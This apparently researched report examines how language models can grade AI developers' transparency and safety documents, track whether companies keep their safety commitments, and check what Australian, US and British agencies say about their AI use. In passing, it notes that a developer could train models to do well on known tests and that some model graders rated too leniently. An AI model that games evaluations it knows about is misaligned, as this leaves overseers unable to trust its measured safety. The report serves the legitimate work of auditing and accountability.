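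Judging whether a document complies with a law is harder than judging whether it discloses a fact. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on judging compliance. Developers rarely publish the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so a language model wrote 120 excerpts about fictional systems, such as credit-scoring software, and built violations into many of them. Three people with legal training rated from 1 to 5 how likely each excerpt was to comply with a given article of the Act.

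Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings came closest to the experts', with a weighted kappa of 0.863 against their median rating, and were within one point of that median on all but 7 excerpts. The experts agreed less well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651), but this does not mean the model is a better judge than they are. The two statistics are not directly comparable, and the median of three ratings is easier to match than any one expert's rating because it smooths out individual leanings.

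Some models gave lenient ratings. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the excerpt above the experts' median in 54.2 percent of cases and below it in 1.7 percent. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its ratings became less lenient but matched the experts' less closely overall. Newer models may do better, but a team can only find out by testing the one it plans to use.

Agreement was weakest in *MetaGAI* (2026), which collected general impressions of quality. Two doctoral students rated machine-written model and data cards from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. Ratings by one model, GPT-OSS-120B, correlated with theirs at 0.09 and 0.19, which is almost no relationship. The studies differ in their models and statistics, but they suggest that rubrics should use narrow questions ("Does the document give a figure for emissions?") instead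 of broad ones ("How complete is this card?").

Researchers could check a model's scores for safety frameworks against the 780 human grades that SaferAI has published. But newer models may have been trained on those grades, so a fair test would also need people to grade some frameworks that were published later.

### One company, three scores

xAI shows how far scores can diverge. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best developers, at about 80 percent, while the Transparency Index puts it in joint last place.

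| | AI Transparency Atlas | Transparency Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's score | About 80% | 14 out of 100 | 16% |
| Subject | Public documentation of xAI's models | Grok 3 and the company's practices | xAI's safety framework |
| Criteria | 36 items in three grades | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 65 criteria in seven grades |
| Weights | 45% on safety evaluation and critical risks | Equal | Four equal groups |
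| Sources | Web search | Material published by xAI | The framework alone |
| Graders | Three language models | Two people | One person, then two reviewers |

A score has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. Agreement between graders doesn't establish this, since two people who count a document's pages will agree perfectly, but a page count doesn't measure transparency. The Atlas and the Index are both meant to measure transparency, so at least one of their scores for xAI must be measuring something else, or measuring transparency in a different place.

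Newer documentation probably explains part of the gap. The Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed xAI's November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, which covers refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. Their paper doesn't list the xAI models behind the 80 percent. To reach that score, xAI needed at least 25 of the Atlas's 45 points for safety evaluation and critical risks, even with full marks on everything else. For Grok 3, it earned none of the Index's ten points for risks and the measures against them.

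Newer models can't fully explain the gap. Meta and Anthropic also score about 80 percent in the Atlas but only 31 and 46 in the Index, and the Atlas covers the families of their flagship models in the Index, Llama 4 and Claude 4.

Differences in weighting explain only part of the gap between xAI's scores on the Index and the Atlas. The Index has 34 indicators on resources, where xAI earned one point, and the Atlas gives resources much less weight. But without those 34 indicators, xAI would still score only 20 percent on the Index, or 13 points out of 66.

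Strictness probably matters more. In the Index, a company earns the point for basic model properties only if it discloses the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. If a developer gives a good overview of its model, including the inputs and outputs, but keeps the size and architecture secret, it would not earn that point. The same disclosure would earn up to 7 points in the Atlas, which has separate items for the overview, the inputs and the outputs.

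The Index also counts only what the company has published. Mamirov and colleagues describe no such restriction on their web search, so an outsider's article about Grok could count as xAI's disclosure. Finally, the three grading models may have given overly high scores, as o3-mini did in AIReg-Bench. Mamirov and colleagues don't name the models, so readers can't check whether any of them graded its own developer.

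The 80 percent therefore shows only that a web search finds text on most of the Atlas's topics for xAI's models. The score of 14 means that xAI had officially published few of the specific facts about Grok 3 that the Index covers. SaferAI's 16 percent rates the strength of the commitments in xAI's framework, regardless of what the company discloses elsewhere. None of the three scores measures whether Grok is safe.

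Safety assessments can conflict in the same way. SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that they count only explicit commitments in each company's safety framework, where Meta does relatively well, while other scorecards also credit safety research and model cards.

### Do the scores reward long documents?

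A common objection to document scores is that they reward writing instead of safe practice. Some rubrics make this more likely. Xu and colleagues give each topic the highest grade it earns in any document, so publishing another document can raise a developer's score but never lower it. A web search also finds more about a developer that publishes more. A company could describe its safety tests at length, release a model that failed them, and still score well.

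Companies can also readily shape their text to fit published criteria. In 2025, the Index team gave companies examples of good disclosures, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the examples' format. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95. Nothing suggests that the answers are false, and one aim of the Index is to get companies to disclose more.

Companies can use a scoring system's weights to decide where to add text. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that, because their weights favour safety, a developer could raise its score by concentrating on the safety sections and neglecting the others. Their weights also depend on the topics covered, whatever the results, so a thorough account of jailbreak tests the model failed would score as highly as a thorough account of tests it passed. Some of the weights are odd, too. The model's version number is worth 2 points, while the results of red-teaming,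 in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, are worth 1.

Mamirov and colleagues reply that superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, that the three models grade the quality of the text as well as its presence, and that selective disclosure will stand out when readers compare a company with its peers or follow it over time. The first two points are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them by grading padded documents.

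Quoted evidence is a stronger safeguard against errors by the grader, because anyone can check whether a quotation exists and supports the grade. But it doesn't show whether the quoted statement is true, and outsiders often have no second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases.

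Expert spot checks can catch text that sounds specific but commits the company to nothing. They are most useful on high grades, where an empty passage does the most damage. But the experts, like the model, read only the company's documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, under which a company could earn a good grade for defining risk thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. Grading the text also can't show whether companies follow their frameworks.

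A team could easily test whether length alone raises scores by adding generic paragraphs to the twelve frameworks and grading them again. It could also cut repetition, which should leave the scores unchanged. Each round would take 780 grades, which is a lot of work for people but little for a language model. The team should also publish each document's length next to its score, because length can create differences that have nothing to do with openness, as it did between investment advisers' brochures and websites.

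Some projects test the AI systems themselves rather than documents about them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers evidence relevant to the EU code of practice partly by sending models harmful requests, for example about cyberattacks and weapons. A developer can't improve its results on such tests by writing a longer model card, but it could train its models to do well on tests it knows about.

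## Tracking whether AI developers keep their commitments

A developer whose safety framework scores well has made clear promises but may not keep them. Checking whether it did requires a record of each promise and later evidence. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work, mostly with promises about business or the environment. The models recognise promises fairly well in short passages but are poor at judging whether a company kept them.

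### From a promise to a record

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House. On December 3 they agreed on dates for some of its steps. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

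That sentence contains 12 promises, because any of the six companies could form a team without hiring an auditor, or the reverse. A tracker needs a separate record for each one. The record for OpenAI's auditor might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI |
| Action | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| Condition | None stated |
| Deadline | December 31, 2026 |
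| Evidence that would show fulfilment | A dated statement naming the auditor and its task, ideally confirmed by the auditor |
| Evidence that would not | A plan to hire someone, or a contract with the firm that audits the company's accounts |
| Status on December 6, 2026 | Not yet due |

The tracker should fill in the evidence fields before the deadline, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing what the company did. It also has to settle unclear wording in advance. For example, the statement's wording would let a company that already had a safety team say that it had formed one.

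*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, so tracking them for the six companies takes 30 records. Some commitments are easier to break than others. The companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, so a company that planned a meeting and then cancelled it could still say it had aimed to do so. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise on December 31 before its auditor had examined anything.

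Even these dates are an improvement on the September accord, which contained four commitments without deadlines. A tracker could not have marked any of them late. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) had raised questions about the accord's enforcement before the text was released.

If a company has announced no auditor by January 1, the right status is "no public evidence" rather than "broken", because it may have hired one quietly. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the promises companies make in an initial public offering (IPO), when they first sell shares to the public. It sorts promises into five outcomes: delivered, partially delivered, not delivered, reversed and indeterminate. A promise counts as "not delivered" only if its deadline has passed and there is positive evidence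 of failure. "Reversed" requires evidence that the company abandoned or contradicted the promise.

Their "indeterminate" outcome covers missing evidence, deadlines that have not passed and claims that nobody could test. A tracker of AI developers should keep these apart, because the first calls for more searching, the second for waiting and the third for asking the company what it meant. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek politics, labels a promise "deferred" when a law leaves the details to a later government decree that may never appear. This label would also be useful when a safety framework promises to define a risk threshold in a future version.

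### Recognising a promise

The first multilingual dataset for this step comes from corporate reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Seki, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Promise*, collected 3,010 passages in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each passage, human annotators answered four questions:

1. Does it contain a promise?
2. Does it give evidence that the company is acting on the promise?
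3. Is the link between promise and evidence clear, unclear or misleading?
4. When could a reader check the result: within two years, in two to five years, later, or at no particular time?

Seki and colleagues then gave the same questions to GPT-4o, along with the six most similar passages that people had already labelled. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

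| Task | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Evidence | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Clarity | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Timing | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The Korean score for clarity is high, but people had labelled about 95 percent of the Korean pairs "clear", so a model that always gave that answer would almost always be right. The Chinese scores may be low because much of the information in those reports is in tables and figures.

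The examples helped most where the labels needed judgement. They raised the score for timing in all five languages, including from 0.41 to 0.57 in Korean. A team that tracks AI developers could likewise label a few dozen safety commitments and show the model the ones most similar to each new commitment.

The organisers also ran a public contest on these tasks. *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from ten teams, with GPT-4o and the six examples as the baseline. The best English entry averaged 0.678 across the four tasks, against 0.677 for the baseline. The best French entry, built on Llama 3.1, scored 0.677 against 0.661. No team beat the baseline's average in Japanese (0.606) or Korean (0.636), while in Chinese the winner reached 0.561 against 0.360. The winning English team did better at recognising promises (0.760) than at judging timing (0.526), which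 a tracker needs to know when to check again.

Neither project tested whether companies kept their promises, although *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* describes the labels as fulfilled, partially fulfilled and broken. The evidence came from the same report as the promise, so a company could get the best labels for a clear promise and a clear account of its first steps, even if it abandoned the plan a month later.

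The tests also contain few deceptive cases. Of the 508 promise-evidence pairs that Seki and colleagues tabulate, people labelled 10 "misleading". Chen and colleagues describe one such pattern, in which a company announces a future policy next to unrelated past data. An AI developer could do this by placing old test results beside a promise about its next model.

Finding promises in a long document is harder than recognising them in a short passage. Kannan and colleagues had three people mark the forward-looking claims in each of 50 IPO filings from 2011 to 2025, and kept the 5,066 claims that at least two people had marked. The filings averaged about 208,000 tokens, and the claims averaged 37. Of ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score, at 0.28. It found 66 percent of the claims, but for each claim it found, it also wrongly flagged nearly five other passages.

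Some of those extra passages may be reasonable finds, because the models' instructions allowed some statements that the human annotators left out, and the scoring penalised a model that split one claim into two. Missed claims matter more for tracking AI commitments. Many safety commitments are about governance, and nine of the ten models had their lowest recall on claims about governance, compliance, leadership and culture. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 40 percent of these, compared with 75 percent of claims about market opportunity. This weakness matters most for promises in long filings, since a person can read a safety framework in full.

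Models also merged separate commitments into one claim. With the accord, this would put the team commitment and the auditor commitment in a single record, and no status would be correct for a company that had met only one of them.

### Judging whether the company kept it

The next step is to find later evidence and decide what it shows. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2025) does this for political pledges by building a timeline of events, collected from many sources as they appear. It uses a timeline because evidence that a government is keeping a pledge usually arrives in pieces. Earlier methods reduced the task to classifying documents.

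A timeline's usefulness depends on which events it includes. *TimelineAgent* (2026) gives the example of the British Labour Party's pledge to introduce free breakfast clubs in every primary school. A news report that one school opens a breakfast club at 7:45 shares most of the pledge's important words but does not show that the government is acting on it. A report that 25 schools in Devon were among the first to offer free clubs is more relevant, but it still describes a local change rather than a national one. For the accord, a similar mistake would be to include a news story about OpenAI's financial auditor.

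Kannan and colleagues compared the final judgements of people and eight models on 1,000 of the IPO claims. People assigned outcomes using later company filings. The models judged each claim from up to eight passages, which a search had picked from annual reports and web pages. The table shows how many claims people and three of the models assigned to each outcome.

| Outcome | People | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-6 Luna | Llama 3.1 8B |
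|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 369 | 507 | 208 | 45 |
| Partially delivered | 296 | 77 | 248 | 466 |
| Not delivered | 31 | 15 | 2 | 89 |
| Reversed | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Indeterminate | 297 | 253 | 404 | 20 |
| No valid judgement | 0 | 139 | 136 | 380 |
| Same outcome as people | | 44.1% | 38.4% | 18.1% |

Gemma, the most accurate of the eight models, scored only slightly above the 36.9 percent that a program would get by answering "delivered" every time. The models also made different kinds of errors. Gemma's ratings were too favorable, GPT-6 Luna often gave no verdict, and Llama rated almost half of the claims as partially delivered.

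Broken promises matter most for monitoring, and the results for them are worse. People labeled 38 claims as not delivered or reversed. GPT-6 Luna gave only four claims either label, so it found at most about a tenth of the failures.

These results probably understate what the best current systems can do. The models were small or old, several ran with their reasoning switched off, and the search may have missed the filings that the human annotators used. Some claims also received no judgement because the search found no evidence or the model returned an invalid answer. Excluding those claims, Gemma's accuracy was 51 percent. A stronger model would still need the right documents. The system checks that each quotation appears in its source. This stops a model from inventing evidence, but the quotation may still not support the verdict.

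The system can also score each company by averaging the outcomes of its claims. A delivered claim earns 1 point, a partial one 0.5, a failure 0 and a reversal −0.5, with more weight for claims that are easier to verify. The average excludes indeterminate claims, which is fair to companies whose deadlines have not passed but gives others a reason not to disclose failures, since an unreported failure does not lower the average. Kannan and colleagues therefore report the share of claims they could assess alongside the score, and an AI tracker should do the same.

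### What people found when they did it by hand

In 2023, the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks the companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from these commitments, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. The researchers looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Perplexity, a language-model search service, helped find documents, and people did all the scoring.

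The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent. The commitment to protect model weights (the files that would let a thief run the model) had the lowest average, at 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. That figure is inflated because companies that don't make models for generating audio or images received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent. An automated tracker needs a "does not apply" status to avoid this problem.

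Vague wording made scoring difficult. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 percent. If each said yes about 53 percent of the time, as in the final scores, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51, well below the 0.78 estimated above for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Some indicators, such as whether a company protects children, have no obvious threshold. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

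A score of zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept the others without saying so. A score of one does not show that the commitment changed what the company did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway.

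The 480 published scores, each with a justification and references, would make a good test for an automated tracker. Developers should give the tracker the same documents and compare its answers with the final scores. Answering "yes" every time would match about 53 percent of them. A tracker that matched 75 percent would do so about as often as the two researchers initially agreed with each other.

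Wang and colleagues also recommend changes that would make tracking easier. Commitments should state what evidence counts as completion, apply to companies whose business they fit, and require a public report, for instance after six months. The accord's new deadlines make its promises easier to check, but they don't include one for publishing the auditors' findings.

### Comparing versions of a policy

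Many of the most important safety promises are conditional. Meta's promise to stop development, for example, applies only if a model reaches the company's critical threshold, so for now outsiders may have nothing to check except whether the promise itself changes.

A tracker first saves a dated copy of each version of a company's commitments. Software then compares the old and new versions and marks the differences. This produces too many results, because companies move sections and polish sentences, so a language model has to match each old promise with its new counterpart by meaning. A commitment is weaker if the company could now do something that would have broken the old promise, even if the wording is similar.

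Suppose a framework said, "We will stop training if a model reaches the critical threshold."

| Invented revision | Result |
|---|---|
| "If a model reaches the critical threshold, we will halt training." | Reworded |
| "We will consider stopping training if a model reaches the critical threshold." | Weaker action |
| "We will stop training if a model reaches the critical threshold, unless a competitor has a similar model." | Weaker condition |
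| The sentence is identical, but the definitions section sets a higher threshold. | Weaker, with no change to the sentence |

Comparing single sentences would miss the last case, so the model needs the definitions, footnotes and appendices of both versions. It should quote both texts so that a person can check its answer.

A language model that only looked for softer verbs would have missed a change in the 2023 White House commitments. In July, they covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A company whose models trailed the leaders might never have had a model covered by the July wording, but the September wording covered any model that beat the company's own best. The change therefore strengthened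 the commitments for weaker developers and made little difference for the leader.

OpenAI weakened its safety framework on one point in April 2025. The December 2023 version allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These conditions include acknowledging the adjustment publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with them, the new version permits conduct that the old one did not. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, records such policy changes in a public log called Watchtower.

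The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in July 2026 that four developers had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Developers usually cite competition as the reason. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but the same argument applied when developers first made these promises, and a promise to pause has little value if it lapses as soon as pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage.

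A tracker should record such a change as "withdrawn" or "weakened", with the date and the company's reason, and keep the old record. It should use "broken" only if the company crossed the old threshold while the old version was in force.

Comparing versions can also show that a company kept a promise to revise a document. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), which tracks commitments in workplace projects, gives GPT-4o a promise, the conversation around it and two versions of the document. The model checks whether the later version contains the promised change. Text already in the earlier version does not count, and neither does republishing the document. Under the same rules, an AI developer would get no credit for putting a new date on an old framework.

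### What only an insider or an auditor can see

Outsiders cannot answer three kinds of question from public documents. They cannot tell whether a developer ran safety tests that it did not publish, or whether it ran them properly. They cannot inspect the security of its model weights, and the developer has good reason not to describe that security in detail. They also cannot see how managers made a decision, for example whether the managers knew that a model had reached a threshold when they approved its release.

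The accord promises internal controls that, according to The Jerusalem Post, are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company can publish a plan for these controls, and a language model can confirm that the plan exists, but neither shows that the controls work.

A third-party compliance review could answer many of these questions. The reviewer would start from the same promise records and ask for internal evidence on each one, such as dated test logs, a list of the people who can access the model weights, or the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. The reviewer would also interview staff and check a sample of the logs against the original data. The public report could then give the status of every promise without revealing the security details behind it. Large developers in Illinois will need annual independent audits from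 2028.

The time engineers spend answering a reviewer's questions would probably cost a developer more than the reviewer's fees. If a framework contained 60 commitments and each took 10 hours to review at $300 an hour, the fees would total $180,000, which is small for a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Access is also a security risk, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its weights becomes another target for thieves. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and computers, but this gives the company more control over what they see.

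Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. Under the accord, the developer hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. People with enough expertise to judge safety tests have often worked for developers, or may want to. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the auditor, or if the auditor had to publish a list of the evidence the developer refused to provide.

A review that finds no broken commitments can also mislead readers. A reviewer who checks compliance does not judge how strict the commitments are, so a developer with weak commitments can pass easily, while one with strict commitments may fail on several. This gives companies a reason to weaken their frameworks before a review. A published review should therefore quote each commitment and note any change since the previous review. A language model can then match the findings to the commitment records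 and list the commitments that the reviewer did not examine.

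## Checking what governments say about AI

Australia is the best place to begin checking what governments say about AI, because two research groups have collected the transparency statements that its agencies must publish.

### What Australian agencies disclose

In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) built the first dataset of these statements, AITS-101. In November 2025 they searched the website of every agency they believed the rules covered. They found 101 statements and 72 agencies without one.

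The second number depends on which agencies have to publish. In February 2026, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) listed 30 possibly covered agencies without a findable statement. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considers all 30 out of scope. By June 2026, a tracker at the Australian National University (ANU) listed 112 of 126 agencies as having published, 11 as exempt and 3 as late. Some agencies published between these counts, but most of the difference comes from using different lists of agencies. If 112 of the 173 agencies on Pan and colleagues' list had published, 61 would still be missing. A monitor therefore needs a settled list of the agencies that must publish before accusing any of failing to. The ADM+S Centre has asked the government for such a list.

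Pan and colleagues' annotators then labelled all 2,923 sentences in the statements. The table shows how many statements contain at least one passage in each of ten categories.

| Category | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 100% |
| Date or frequency of updates | 98% |
| Contact details | 94% |
| Monitoring measures | 92% |
| Usage patterns, such as workplace productivity | 91% |
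| Usage domains, such as law enforcement | 80% |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% |
| Impact on the public | 74% |
| General introduction | 58% |
| Definition of AI | 41% |

Agencies write much more about compliance than about how they use AI, with an average of 8.2 passages per statement on compliance and 3.4 on usage patterns. About a quarter of the statements have nothing on how AI affects the public.

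Only 40.59 percent of statements define AI, and whether a claim is true can depend on the definition. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, does not count "rules-based analytics" as AI. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency can take rules a model learned from data and write them into a fixed program. The program may keep the faults of the training data, yet under such a definition the agency could truthfully write that it is not AI. If a statement says "we do not use AI" without defining the term, a checker can't tell which systems the claim covers.

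Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often say what they don't use AI for. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. Such statements are specific enough to be proved wrong, but the agencies seldom explain how the human review works or how often staff overrule the software.

### What a check on ten cases can support

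The government's standard also requires plain language. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each statement and 50 other government documents on four yes-or-no criteria from the government's style manual.

| Criterion | Transparency statements that passed | Other documents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple words | 0% | 6% |
| Little jargon, abbreviations explained | 5% | 14% |
| Personal pronouns | 52% | 64% |
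| Inclusive language | 100% | 100% |

To test GPT-5's grading, one experienced researcher graded ten randomly chosen cases. Cohen's kappa between the researcher's grades and GPT-5's was 0.70, which Pan and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. They used GPT-5's grades for everything else.

Ten cases are enough to show that a grader is very unreliable, but not that its errors are rare. If GPT-5 were right only half the time, it would have about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine of ten right. Yet even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent.

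The kappa may also make GPT-5 look like a better grader than it is, because two of the criteria had the same result for every statement. If the figure pools all four criteria, a grader who failed every document on the first two and passed every document on the last two, without opening any, would agree with GPT-5 on about 87 percent of the grades across the collection, which gives a kappa of about 0.73. So a kappa of 0.70 doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell a plain statement from an obscure one.

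The result for jargon is the weakest. Only about five statements passed, so a random sample of ten would miss all of them 59 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 sometimes marked down abbreviations in the official names of laws and institutions. Since every statement discusses compliance, this error could account for part of the gap between 5 and 14 percent.

The broader finding that the statements are hard to read doesn't depend on GPT-5, because a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length put the median statement at a college reading level. A person could have graded the 101 statements, which total only about 56,000 words. For a larger collection, a team would need to audit a sample of several hundred grades and apply the corrections for labelling errors described earlier.

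### Following every change

AITS-101 is a snapshot. Swift (2025), in *APS AI Tracker*, presents the ANU tracker, which also keeps the versions that agencies overwrite. ANU Cybernetic Studio's *About this tracker* describes the method:

1. Each day, a program visits every agency's statement and saves a copy in Git, the system programmers use to log edits to their code.
2. The program compares the new copy with the last one and records the words that changed. It leaves out reformatting and glitches that later reverse themselves.
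3. It strips links, punctuation and capital letters from each passage and searches the other statements for the same words. A separate search looks for standard phrases from the Digital Transformation Agency's template.
4. It calculates an originality score, the share of a statement's text that is neither shared with other agencies nor taken from the template.
5. It measures how similar each pair of whole statements is, using embeddings from an OpenAI model and the cosine between them.

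On June 12, 2026, the tracker held 112 statements and 436 changes. The Museum of Australian Democracy alone accounted for 31 of the changes, so a high count doesn't show that an agency's use of AI has changed much. The tracker doesn't classify edits by whether they weaken a statement. A language model could sort them as described for developers' safety frameworks.

The tracker found 175 groups of passages shared between agencies. In 81 of them, it recorded one agency adding the passage first and others following. In 53, the first agency already had the passage when tracking began, and in 41, several agencies tied for the earliest date. ANU Cybernetic Studio's *Reading the data* warns that even in the 81 clearest cases, the order doesn't prove who wrote the passage, because both agencies could have taken it from an internal draft. The tracker started in November 2025, nine months after the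 statements fell due, so it missed the period when agencies first borrowed from one another.

If a passage shares its wording with other agencies' statements, the agency didn't write it from scratch, but it may still be true. Some shared wording is trivial. ANU Cybernetic Studio's page *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, for example, marks the title "Artificial intelligence transparency statement" as shared with nine other agencies. Some agencies also have good reason to use the same words. The Senate and House of Representatives departments both get their computing from the Department of Parliamentary Services, so the same description of its controls may be accurate for both.

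Copied text is more suspicious when it describes safeguards. If a museum and a benefits agency describe human review in identical words, at least one is probably not describing its own procedure. A reviewer could ask both for their actual procedures.

The embeddings behind the similarity scores mostly capture what a text is about, so "we use AI to assess claims" and "we do not use AI to assess claims" would probably get a high similarity score. A high score can help a reviewer find statements to compare, but it isn't evidence that two agencies do the same thing.

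### Inventories of individual systems

Unlike Australian agencies, US federal agencies must list their individual uses of AI. Their public inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) treats the latest edition as a near-census of AI applications and uses it to study what kinds of AI organisations adopt. But agencies fill in the entries themselves, and the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed.

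British public bodies publish similar records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 records from 73 bodies. The difference from the US total reflects reporting rules at least as much as AI use. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes the British records as self-declared, with no outside verification or statutory basis.

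To check an inventory over time, a researcher must find the same system in successive editions. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) did this for the US inventory, which has no permanent identifiers. They first matched identical identifiers and titles. For the remaining entries, software scored possible pairs by how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were, and proposed the best matches. One of the researchers then reviewed the promising pairs.

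That review was necessary because the scores didn't reliably distinguish matches from non-matches. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which were the same system, scored 0.51, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which were different systems, scored 0.48. A language model might do better, but Das and colleagues didn't test one, and there was no set of known matches to test it on.

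Of the 1,332 uses of AI linked between the 2024 and 2025 editions, 272 had been classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 the government merged the rights and safety labels into one, "high-impact", defined by the same kinds of effects, and 44 of the 272 uses fell outside it. Agencies do not have to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for uses outside the category. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which requires no explanation, and did not explain the change for 18 of those 28.

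The other 16 went into a category that does require a written justification. Agencies wrote 109 justifications for the 110 entries in that category, but only 69 were distinct. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which restates the official definition, for all 32 of its entries.

### One tool, two classifications

PATTERN is a tool that scores federal prisoners on their risk of reoffending. The scores help determine who can use earned credits to leave prison early. The Justice Department's 2024 inventory had two entries for PATTERN, both classified as rights-impacting. The 2025 inventory also had two, and both listed the same output, a recidivism risk score. The Office of Justice Programs classified its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not classify its own that way.

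A program could find this conflict without outside evidence, because the names and outputs match but the classifications differ. Deciding who is right takes more work, because the classification depends on what each agency does with the score. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Two offices could therefore use the same score differently and both be correct. But the Bureau runs the prisons, so its use is the more likely of the two to be high-impact.

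An investigator would need the Bureau's instructions to staff and its reasons for the classification. If the instructions make the score decisive for early release, the classification is wrong. If staff can override the score, the investigator would also want to know how often they do. The two entries don't show an intent to mislead, because separate offices may have filled in the form without consulting each other.

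### More answers, or different agencies answering

Changes in a government's forms can look like changes in its openness, so Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required one in both 2024 and 2025. Among the matched AI uses for which agencies had to report whether personal information was involved, 102 gained an answer in 2025 and 90 lost one. The Justice Department accounted for 100 of the gains because it had left the question blank for every use in 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 76 of the losses because it left the question blank for every use in 2025. The total number of answers therefore changed little, even though one department had started answering and another had stopped.

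The questions also change, and the 2025 form dropped the 2024 question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement. Only 26 of the 1,332 matched uses had to report on impact assessments in both years. If a monitor treated every missing answer as concealment, most of what it flagged would be the result of changes to the form.

### Reading strategies and laws by machine

National AI strategies are longer and vaguer than inventory entries, and researchers have often coded them by hand. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), people checked each strategy against a list of goals, approaches and principles.

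Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested whether models can compare policy documents. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) covers ten documents and 15 topics, such as data quality and international cooperation. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities in each document and assigned them to topics. Five other models then compared the British AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of the other nine documents and rated their similarity on every topic from 0 to 5.

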